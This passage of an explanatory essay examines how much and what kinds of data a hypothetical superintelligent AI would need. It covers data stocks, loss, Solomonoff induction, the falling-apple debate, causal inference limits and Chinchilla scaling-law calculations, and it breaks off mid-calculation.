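# How much data a superintelligent system would need, and whether data could hold it back

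## What it would mean to have data on everything

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that does far better than the best people in practically every field. The AI systems of 2026 outdo experts at some tasks but lag well behind them at others, and they tend to be weak in fields where little data exists. A system without such gaps would need a great deal of data, including writing and other products of human culture, scientific measurements, and recordings of the world as it changes from cameras, microphones and other sensors. How much data it would need, of what kinds, and how accurate the data would have to be are open questions.

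The answer matters for forecasts of how fast AI will develop. Some of the boldest describe a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up AI research by improving software, without more chips. These forecasts assume that the data for each new generation of systems already exists or that AI systems can make it, and there are reasons to doubt this. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, projected that language models would use up the public stock of human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Forecasters also extrapolate the rate at which developers get the same ability out of less computing, and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), finds it plausible that much of this gain came from better data. If better data becomes harder to get, the extrapolation is too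 optimistic, although Davidson expects this to slow the explosion rather than prevent it.

"Data on everything" makes sense only as shorthand for data that is plentiful, varied and accurate enough for a system to work out the rest or go and find it. Literally complete data is out of reach, since no archive holds the position of every grain of sand. It is also unnecessary. A good chemist, for example, can predict the outcome of a reaction that nobody has ever run.

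### How a model learns from data

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, read text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Three English words make about four tokens on average, according to Our World in Data, a publisher of research and statistics on global problems. The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and each developer can choose its own. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a Korean model, describes a tokenizer that can fuse several common words into a single token. The text in a training run of 12.5 trillion of these tokens would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it was compared with.

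Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Amazon's Ergo, a coding model from December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Most of the adjustment happens in pretraining, when the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this process trillions of times.

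Loss is the model's average error at this task, and lower is better. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T, it is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. With logarithms to base 2, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the sum, a token at one eighth adds 3 bits, and a token of which the model was certain adds nothing. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Since tokenizers differ, developers who want to compare models often divide by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. By Amazon's own measurement, which Mint reports, Ergo reaches 0.1559 nats per byte on computer code that was not in its training data. That is about 0.22 bits, and it amounts to giving each successive byte of the real code a probability of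 roughly 86% (as a geometric average).

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of fully open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes a setup typical of current practice. The model acts in an environment such as a search engine, a simulated user or a sealed-off computer. A verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether an answer or action is right, scores the outcome. Training then updates the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The developer must supply tasks and a way to check them, and the model's attempts become the training data. A count of pretraining tokens therefore leaves out part of what goes into a modern model.

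### Quantity, quality and coverage

Data can fall short in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Davidson's essay for Forethought distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, a division it credits to Herbie Bradley. A developer short of quantity needs more of what it already has, such as encyclopedia articles or coding exercises at the same level of difficulty. Poor-quality data contains examples of the right skills, but at too low a level. The developer can filter out the worst of it, or pay experts to write step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems. Coverage is lacking when the knowledge or skill does not appear in the dataset at all.

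One of Davidson's examples of missing coverage is complicated by the fact that a dataset can cover a subject without recording how experts work in it. Suppose a dataset holds thousands of finished financial models in spreadsheets but no record of anybody building one. It covers finance, but it lacks the order in which an expert tries things, notices an error and goes back, and a million more finished spreadsheets would not supply that. A great deal of human skill may be missing from data in the same way, because people publish results far more often than the work that led to them.

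Two of the terms translate directly into measures of the data a superintelligence would need. Quantity is volume, in tokens or bytes. Diversity is naturally measured by coverage, the share of relevant facts, skills and situations that appear in a dataset at all. Quality corresponds less neatly to fidelity, which is how accurately and in how much detail data records its subject. A sharp video of a clumsy surgeon has high fidelity but, in Davidson's sense, low quality. For data that a model is supposed to imitate, the skill on display matters at least as much as the sharpness of the record. A thermometer reading displays no skill, so its quality depends almost entirely on fidelity. A system meant to excel at both surgery and climate science would need skilled demonstrations as well as accurate, detailed measurements.

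### Orders of magnitude

The developers of the leading closed models mostly do not disclose the size of their training sets, so the best current figures come from open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Four of the K2-Horizon models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and the largest model in the family trained on 15.1 trillion. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the smaller of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. The highest figure is 45 trillion tokens, which Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives for Inkling, a model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, repeats the number but says the company's documentation of its training data contains almost nothing of interest. For comparison, Our World in Data puts GPT-2, from 2019, at an estimated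 4 billion tokens, and GPT-4, from 2023, at almost 13 trillion.

The far end of the scale is all the digital data in the world, which *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates at 180 to 200 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). The essay converts tokens of text to bytes at 6 terabytes per trillion tokens.

| Body of data | Tokens | Size at 6 bytes a token | Source |
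|---|---|---|---|
| Language a person hears and reads before adulthood | about 200 million | 1.2 gigabytes | rough estimate |
| English Wikipedia, September 2024 | about 6 billion | 37 gigabytes | Our World in Data |
| K2-Horizon training corpus | 22 trillion | 130 terabytes | *K2-Horizon* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro training set | 33 trillion | 200 terabytes | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Inkling training set (text, images, audio, video) | 45 trillion | not comparable | Hugging Face |
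| Public human-written text | about 300 trillion (90% interval 100 to 1,000 trillion) | 1.8 petabytes | Villalobos and colleagues |
| All digital data in the world | no meaningful count | 180 to 200 zettabytes | IFP |

The table is useful for little more than comparing orders of magnitude. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 11% of the 300 trillion estimated by Villalobos and colleagues, but that is not the share of the world's public text that the model was trained on. The 300 trillion is an effective stock, which leaves out low-quality text and counts usable text more than once where repeated training on it still helps. Training sets also contain synthetic material, which is produced by models and makes up about 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon corpus.

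### Bytes, information and use

At the table's rate of 6 bytes a token, the 300 trillion tokens of public text worth training on come to 300 × 10¹² × 6 = 1.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1.8 petabytes. The lower estimate of the world's digital data is 180 × 10²¹ = 1.8 × 10²³ bytes, so this text is one hundred-millionth of the total.

One could conclude from this that AI developers have hardly begun. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* comes close to doing so, estimating that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data. (OpenMined is a non-profit that builds software for sharing data privately. Its founder, Andrew Trask, co-wrote the IFP essay, so the two sources are not independent.) The arithmetic is right, and the limit could be set much lower, because the largest text training set that IFP lists, at 180 terabytes, is a billionth of 180 zettabytes. However, the 180 zettabytes may be the amount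 of data created in a year, not the amount stored and available to use. Miessler's *AI Has the Opposite Data Problem* cites an estimate from the market research firm IDC that the world creates 149 zettabytes a year, much of which nobody keeps, and the IFP figure is close enough to suggest that it may also be a yearly total.

The larger difficulty is that bytes measure storage, not information. Copying a file doubles the bytes and adds no information. Even a single copy of a text takes up more space than its information requires, because much of the text can be predicted from what came before. Loss measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic compares its own models with open ones and reports losses of between 0.62 and 0.71 bits per byte for four leading open models on mathematical problems outside their training data. Each byte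 takes up 8 bits on a disk, so a compression program using one of these models could shrink such text to about a twelfth of its size, and anyone with the same model could restore it exactly. If all public text were as predictable as Magic's mathematical problems, which is doubtful, the 1.8 petabytes would hold about 150 terabytes of information that such a model could not predict.

Information in this technical sense is not the same as useful information. Random static on a screen is perfectly unpredictable, so it carries the maximum of 8 bits per byte, but it contains nothing to learn. A drug's maximum safe dose takes only a few bytes to record and can determine whether a patient lives. Usefulness also depends on the task and the learner, since a model gains nothing from a fact it has already learned. There is no unit for usefulness, so researchers approximate it by training a model on the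 data and measuring how far the loss falls or how much test scores rise.

The gap between size in bytes and usefulness to a model is even wider for pictures. Villalobos and colleagues assume that one second of video is worth about 30 tokens of text, or 180 bytes at 6 bytes a token. A second of high-definition video commonly takes up several hundred thousand bytes. Their exchange rate could be wrong by a large factor, but most of the zettabytes still could not be a thousand or a million times more instructive than text just because they take up more space.

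This weakens the argument from volume, but not IFP's other argument, which is about coverage. Hospitals, banks and factories hold health records, transactions and machine readings that public text does not contain, and they check many of these records because their work depends on them. A small part of this data could be more useful to a very general system than many more web pages.

### Data for training and data in use

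Every row of the table except the last concerns data for learning. A finished system can also take in data while it runs, and much of "everything" can only be obtained this way. No training set can contain tomorrow's weather readings or the blood pressure of a patient who has just arrived. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) states, as is usual, that the model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, the date after which no new material was added.

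A model in use takes in data through its context, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. DeepSeek-V4 and Inkling both accept up to a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. That is enough for several long novels or the manuals of a complicated machine, but only a 33-millionth of the tokens DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed in training. A model can draw on more than its context holds by searching a database or the web and loading only what it needs. It can also learn a new task from material in its context without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson judges that this needs far less data than training from scratch but has large weaknesses for now.

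For plain facts, looking things up can go a long way toward replacing having learned them. DeepSeek trained two models on almost the same number of tokens, one with 284 billion parameters and the other with 1.6 trillion. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller model does worse on tests of knowledge but about as well on reasoning when it has more time to think. This suggests that storing facts takes up much of a large model's capacity. Facts can also be stored outside the model. IFP cites two systems, RETRO and ATLAS, that drew on a separate database of text and matched the performance of GPT-3, a well-known model from 2020, with 25 to 50 times fewer parameters.

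For harder questions, the substitution is only partial. Thinking Machines Lab reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, Inkling answered 29.7% correctly by itself and 46.0% with tools. Tools can include calculation as well as search, so lookup accounts for only some of the gain. Two stronger models in the same comparison gained less, presumably because they had less to look up. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went from 53.3% to 64.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 47.2% to 55.0%. All three still missed more than a third of the questions with tools. Finding the right document does not help a system that cannot understand it, judge its reliability or see how it applies to the problem.

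A superintelligence would therefore need training data rich enough to teach it how to find, judge and apply facts in any field, but that data would not have to include every fact. The system would also need access to records and sensors for particular facts. A developer can later turn what the system reads and does in use into training data for the next version. But the two needs differ in size and kind, and an estimate that adds them together will greatly overstate how much training data is needed.

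## The least data any learner could need

Current models train on tens of trillions of tokens, but that figure depends on how the models learn as well as on how much there is to know. A better learner would presumably need less. To find a lower limit, one can ask what an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and computing power could infer from a given amount of data. The limit is very low for general laws and much higher for particular facts. Some questions can't be settled without the right kind of data, however much other data the reasoner has.

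### Evidence in bits

An ideal reasoner revises its beliefs by Bayesian updating. It starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each. After an observation, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

One bit of data can be expected to remove at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. Suppose there are 1,048,576 hypotheses, all equally probable, and each predicts a definite yes or no to any question. The best question splits them evenly, so either answer removes half. Twenty such questions leave one hypothesis, because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰. An uneven question can remove more than half, but it removes less on average. If an eighth of the hypotheses predict yes, a yes removes seven eighths of them but comes only one time in eight, while a no removes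 just one eighth, so the average is about 22%.

The theoretical minimum is small. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of one in a billion needs only about 30 bits of evidence in its favour to reach even odds, and a single webcam picture contains millions of bits. But most of those bits are irrelevant to any given question, because a bit that is equally likely under two hypotheses doesn't help decide between them.

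### Solomonoff induction

Bayesian updating does not determine which hypotheses to start with or how probable each should be. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed starting with every hypothesis that a computer program can express and giving simpler ones higher probabilities. People also favor simplicity in daily life. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of someone who walks past houses 1, 2 and 3 and expects the next to be 4, although a more complicated numbering scheme could continue with 5.

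Solomonoff's method defines simplicity by program length. The starting probability of a hypothesis ν is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates data in the way ν describes. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. Every hypothesis starts above zero, so enough evidence can make even a very complicated one probable. To predict the next symbol, the reasoner averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. The probability of a string of data x under this mixture is usually written M(x).

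Suppose the data really come from some computable source μ, which the reasoner does not know. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, gives Solomonoff's central result for sequences of 0s and 1s:

Σ_t E[(M(0 | x_{<t}) − μ(0 | x_{<t}))²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ) + O(1).

Here x_{<t} is everything before step t, E is the average over the sequences that μ could produce, and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with the amount of data. In words, the total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the data.

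The mixture includes μ itself, with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so M(x) can never fall below that fraction of μ(x). Taking logarithms shows that the reasoner's total loss exceeds the loss of someone who knew the true source by at most about K(μ) bits, however long the sequence runs. The squared error at each step is no more than (ln 2)/2 times the expected excess loss at that step, which gives the bound.

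For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total comes to about 347, ignoring the constant. A prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the reasoner can expect to make fewer than 35,000 such predictions, however long it runs. That many binary digits would fit in about 4 kilobytes. The bound limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur, so a long run of good predictions doesn't guarantee that the next one will be good.

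### What the bound leaves out

The most obvious omission is computation. Hutter notes that no program can compute M in finite time. A program can approach the value from below, but it cannot determine how close it is. Any real learner must therefore use an approximation, and a small shortfall can matter a great deal.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much prediction error an approximation can add. They considered a predictor whose loss is η bits worse than the ideal, averaged over all possible sources weighted by their starting probabilities. The extra prediction error, averaged the same way, is also on the order of η. For a particular source μ, however, it can reach the order of η × 2^K(μ), where K(μ) is the number of bits needed to describe μ. If η is a thousandth of a bit and μ takes 30 bits to describe, the ideal reasoner's total error is about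 10, while the approximate one's can be around a million.

In their proof, Li and Teng construct a predictor that copies the ideal one except after a rare opening sequence, where it guesses at random for a long stretch. Because the opening is so rare, this hardly affects the average loss. But on a source that always begins that way, all those guesses count toward the loss. Li and Teng offer this as a partial explanation of why language models can do so well on benchmarks and so poorly in unusual situations. The construction is a worst case, and nothing shows that real models come near it. Still, it gives a theoretical reason to care about coverage, because a model with a very low average loss can make large errors on subjects that are rare in its training data. Extra data on those subjects is one remedy.

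The bound is also useful only when K(μ) is small, and K(μ) is large for the real world. A program that generates what a camera sees would need to include the laws of physics, which may be short, but also the position of the camera, the shape of the room and everything else in view. A reasoner can learn the laws from little data and still have to learn nearly all of these details.

### Three frames of a falling apple

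The best-known claim about how little data a superintelligence would need comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, that also makes an argument. It imagines a world much like ours in which the average IQ is 140. One day stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and each change conveys one bit. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived. Scientists study them for years, and one of their two leading theories is that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Further pictures come at ten-year intervals. The second shows the objects moving, the third requires a large correction to the equations of motion, and by the fifth there are few surprises. The scientists show new students the first 32 rows of a picture and test the students' models on the other 224, to check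 that they are not just fitting theories to data they have seen.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newtonian mechanics, but the system would be considering it directly. His reasons are that the physics of our universe is not very complicated in absolute terms, and that mathematicians had invented the geometry Einstein needed before he had a use for it. Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the probability, but he thinks it is a mistake to assume that a limit must be close to what people achieve.

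titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 with a calculation. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, so two apples in view of the webcam should pull on each other. For apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the force is

F = G m₁m₂/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

which titotal rounds down to 2 × 10⁻¹². A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times as much. (The reply's figure for the resulting acceleration is too low by a factor of more than ten, but the correction does not rescue the webcam. In ten seconds each apple would move about a nanometre, or a millionth of a pixel if a pixel covers a millimetre.) When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century, it took a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

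The webcam shows two apples accelerating downwards together, which many theories explain equally well. The camera could be aboard an accelerating spaceship. The ground could pull on everything with a constant force, or objects could simply accelerate when nothing holds them. The reasoner could also explain the frames by attraction between masses, but only by supposing that something about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple lies out of view. Even then, it could not tell whether the attraction weakens with the square of the distance, with the cube or not at all. More frames soon stop helping, because the first twenty frames of a fall already show everything that the two-thousandth does. titotal ends by revealing that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

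The post also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, and some of the comments there improve on Yudkowsky's case. One commenter argued that anyone who had worked out that space has three dimensions would naturally guess an inverse-square law, because an influence that spreads evenly from a point weakens with the square of the distance. titotal agreed that the law would be worth considering, but pointed out that three frames contain no evidence that gravity varies with distance.

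Another commenter questioned whether Newton's theory is the simpler one. Einstein's field equations take few symbols to write, and to a mind used to curved geometry they might seem as natural as Newton's law does to us. Solomonoff's measure counts a program's length and ignores its running time, so Newtonian gravity does not count as simpler just because it is much easier to simulate. titotal conceded that general relativity was the natural next step for Einstein, who already had special relativity and the theory of electromagnetism, but doubted that it would look simple to a reasoner with only three frames. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames.

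One commenter guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte to specify, and another reported that Yudkowsky puts the laws of physics at about 500 bits. A few pictures hold megabytes, which looks like more than enough. The objection is that the reasoner also has to explain how the laws produce these particular pixels, by way of a planet, an apple and a camera. That explanation is far longer than the laws, so the reasoner may favour a theory with clumsier laws and a shorter explanation of the picture. The first commenter allowed a megabyte for the explanation and thought a gigabyte of video might be enough in total. None of these figures comes from an actual calculation, but even a gigabyte is tiny compared with current training sets.

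Yudkowsky's claim holds up on its weaker reading, that general relativity would be on the reasoner's list. This is almost trivial for an ideal reasoner, because Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some probability before any frames arrive. For a real system with finite computing power, it is a bolder claim about how good the system is at inventing theories, and it could well be true. titotal is right to reject a stronger reading, in which the frames make Newton's law probable and give general relativity decent odds. Near the Earth's surface the two theories differ by about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can record, so they give the same probability to every frame and the frames can't change the odds between them.

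The difference matters in practice. Satellite navigation depends on corrections from general relativity, and an engineer who only had the theory on a list would not know whether to apply them. Finding out would take a small amount of very precise data, such as readings from clocks in orbit, and no number of apple videos could replace it.

### Seeing and doing

Particle physics may already be in the position of the reasoner with the webcam. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, observes that physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He lists this "need for data" among the limits on what intelligence can achieve, along with the speed of the outside world, the intrinsic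 complexity of some systems, constraints from humans (such as laws and habits) and the laws of physics. He expects several of these limits to loosen as intelligent systems design better instruments and experiments.

Experiments matter for more than precision. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing, doing and imagining. Data from seeing show how often things occur together. Questions about doing concern what would happen if someone changed something, and questions about imagining concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

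Even with only two variables, observational data can fail to show what an intervention would do. Suppose a survey finds that half of people take a vitamin, and that 80% of those who take it are healthy, against 20% of those who don't. At least three mechanisms would produce exactly these figures, but they do not all imply the same result if everyone had to take the vitamin.

| Mechanism | Healthy among those who chose the vitamin | Healthy if everyone had to take it |
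|---|---|---|
| The vitamin improves health | 80% | 80% |
| Good health leads people to take the vitamin | 80% | 50% |
| Wealth leads to both | 80% | 50% |

A survey of a billion people would measure the percentages to several decimal places but would not help a learner choose between the mechanisms. Solomonoff's bound still holds, because the ideal reasoner would predict the next person's answers about as well as anyone could. But the bound covers only predictions of data from the same source, and a government that made the vitamin compulsory would change the source.

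Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this, called the causal hierarchy theorem. They describe a system by a set of functions, each of which determines one variable from other variables and from outside influences. For almost all such systems, in a precise mathematical sense, observational data do not settle every question about what an intervention would do, and data from interventions do not settle every question about what would have happened under different circumstances. More computing power does not change this. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that, without further assumptions, the limit on observational data holds for every such system.

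The missing information can be small. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of n variables where this information grows as n². For a thousand variables, that is on the order of a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A learner could read petabytes of passive records without obtaining this information.

Assumptions can close part of the gap. If people took the vitamin before anyone measured their health, the second mechanism in the table is ruled out, though wealth could still explain everything. Much of the work by Bareinboim and colleagues is on methods that combine passive data with partial knowledge of what causes what. A system that learns only by reading can also learn the effects of interventions, despite the theorem, because a great deal of text reports on experiments. Someone who reads the results of a clinical trial learns what the treatment does without having given it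 to anyone. But if nobody has tried an intervention and its effects don't follow from known causes, someone has to run the experiment, which can be slow and expensive.

### Chaos and irreducible computation

In some systems, even knowing all the causes does not allow a long forecast. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, an initial measurement error e grows to a size E, at which the forecast is useless, after

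T = d × log₂(E/e) days.

A chaotic system determines how fast forecast errors grow, and better instruments can only reduce the initial error. Suppose that in an imaginary atmosphere errors double every two days, thermometers are accurate to 0.1 degrees, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 5 degrees. Forecasts would then be useful for about 11 days. Thermometers a thousand times as accurate would extend that to about 31 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only about 20 more. Amodei gives the three-body problem, the motion of three masses under their mutual gravity, as a case where even an extremely powerful AI could in general predict only slightly further ahead than people and computers do today. Long-run averages can remain predictable beyond this limit, which is why a region's climate is easier to predict than its weather on a given date.

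In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram argues for a limit that would remain even with perfect measurements. He calls it computational irreducibility. For some systems, the quickest way to find out what they will do is to go through every step. Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The network did well where the pattern was simple, but it usually got the details wrong where the pattern was complicated.

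The experiment is weak evidence about superintelligence, since the network had about 800,000 parameters, over a million times fewer than the largest current models. The general argument is stronger, but it relies on a principle that Wolfram proposed and nobody has proved. Even so, irreducibility restricts computation more than data. A learner that cannot calculate an outcome in advance can sometimes wait and observe it, so it needs live sensors instead of a prediction. Wolfram also expects every irreducible system to have some aspects that are easy to predict, and science has mostly concentrated on those.

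### Facts that have to be recorded

Most of the facts a system would need to know about the world, such as people's birthdays, don't follow from any law. Specifying one day out of 365 takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of eight billion people take about 68 billion bits, or 8.5 gigabytes. They could be compressed a little because births are slightly more common at some times of year. The total is almost a quarter of the size of English Wikipedia for a single fact about each living person, whereas the laws of physics may take only 500 bits.

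An ideal reasoner could recover more from traces than people do. A commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* suggested astronomy as a guide to how much can be recovered. Astronomers can work out from faint light what a star is made of and whether planets orbit it, but not where the islands are on one of those planets. titotal answered that even the successes depend on centuries of experiments on Earth, which established how matter and light behave. Even a superintelligence could not recover information that left no trace, such as the text of a letter that burned before anyone copied it.

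## How current models turn data into ability

Current models are far from ideal reasoners, and no theory gives the amount of data they need, so researchers estimate it by experiment. They train many small models, record how the loss falls as models and datasets grow, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that they can extrapolate to larger sizes.

### The Chinchilla formula

The scaling law that most later work builds on comes from the AI company DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss of each model with

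L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants chosen to match the measured losses. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because nobody can predict every word of a text from the words before it. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent all the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. Both shrink as N and D grow, but ever more slowly.

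Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the 2022 constants fit the results poorly. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and refitted the formula. The original team confirmed that the optimization program behind the 2022 fit had stopped too early. The 2022 paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

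| Fit (loss in nats per token) | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The formula is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test the formula's conclusions. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much data. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974 nats per token. Doubling the data would reduce this by only 0.017, because it would cut the data term (0.075) by 22% and not change the other two. The constants apply to DeepMind's text, tokenizer and training method, so losses on other data are not comparable.

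### What unlimited parameters would save

In the formula, a larger model can make up for a smaller dataset, but only to a point. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel uses this to argue that making models larger cannot by itself make them as data-efficient as people, who learn from thousands to millions of times less data. He calculates that even a model with infinitely many parameters would need only about 10 times less data to reach a given loss.

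The calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, which is one that reaches the lowest loss possible for the computing power spent on it. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles N has to halve D. The best balance is the point where a slight increase in N lowers the parameter term by exactly as much as the matching decrease in D raises the data term. Setting the two changes equal gives

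αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The parameter term is then β/α times the data term, and the loss above the floor is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term vanishes. The data term can then grow to fill the whole of that excess without making the loss any worse. The smaller amount of data D′ that gives the same loss satisfies

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, and so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The 2022 exponents give 1.84^(1/0.2849) ≈ 8.5, and the corrected ones give 2.05^(1/0.3658) ≈ 7.1. Patel's figure is therefore a little high but roughly right. Much of the saving comes from the first increases in model size. With the corrected constants, ten times as many parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of 3.5, and a hundred times as many by a factor of 5.3.

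Patel also says that different constants would not change the nature of the result, and that claim holds up well. If α and β are equal, the factor is 2^(1/β), so a thousandfold saving would require both exponents to be about 0.1, and none of the fits discussed here comes close to that.

The saving depends on which model is used for comparison, though. Developers often train small models on far more data than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. According to the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could match the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 16 trillion tokens with only about 90 billion tokens, or 175 times less data. But a larger, compute-optimal model would need only about 650 billion tokens for that loss, so most of the apparent saving comes from the extra data used to train the small model.

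### Extrapolating the formula

The limits of 7.1 and 8.5 follow only if the formula holds far outside the range in which researchers fitted it. Good evidence supports the formula when parameters and data grow together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the predictable relationship between computing power and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but calls it an observed pattern that may break down beyond current experience. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined DeepMind's advice on balancing model size against data and found it robust.

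The calculation about unlimited parameters goes in another direction, since it lets the model grow while the data stays fixed. This is where the formula does worst. Researchers at Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared it with several hundred training runs and found the largest errors in models that were very large or very small for their data. They attribute this to the plus sign between the two terms, which implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Their alternative is

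L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k below 1, growing the model and the data together helps more than the sum of growing each alone. On the largest of Meta's own runs, which the team had kept out of the fit, the average error fell from 5.2% with the Chinchilla formula to 0.7%. The extra exponent does not affect the derivation above, because it applies equally to both sides. The exponents that Videau and colleagues obtained from their two full sets of runs, with and without k, give savings of 2.7 to 14 times. The range is wide, but it supports Patel's conclusion.

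The estimate of the floor, E, is less certain. On one of the two sets of runs, adding k to the formula lowers E from 0.45 to 0.03. None of the runs was large enough to show where the loss levels off, so the data cannot distinguish a true floor from a term that is still falling slowly. Videau and colleagues do not take the drop to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable.

Even with a fixed formula, different constants can fit the same runs equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. They then extrapolated to 300 times the largest amount of computing in the set. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computing needed to reach the same loss. These forecasts assume 20 tokens per parameter.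 At that ratio, computing grows with the square of the data, so the fits differ by a factor of about 4 to 12 in the data needed.

Careful forecasts can be much more accurate than this suggests. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted several forecasting methods to small runs from Delphi, an open series of training runs, and used them to predict seven larger ones. The largest used 333 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The Delphi team's earlier forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, and a standard Chinchilla fit by 0.149. All the runs followed one training recipe, which makes prediction easier.

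The argument about parameters also applies only to a particular recipe, because the formula's constants describe models of a certain design trained in a certain way. If the formula roughly holds, making current models bigger cannot close a thousandfold gap. But a better way of learning could follow a different curve, which this calculation does not limit.

### What a small gap in loss can hide

Suppose that a developer could train on all 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for public text. The data term would then be

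410.7/(3 × 10¹⁴)^0.28 ≈ 0.036

with the exponent printed in 2022, or 0.031 with the unrounded one. With the corrected constants it would be

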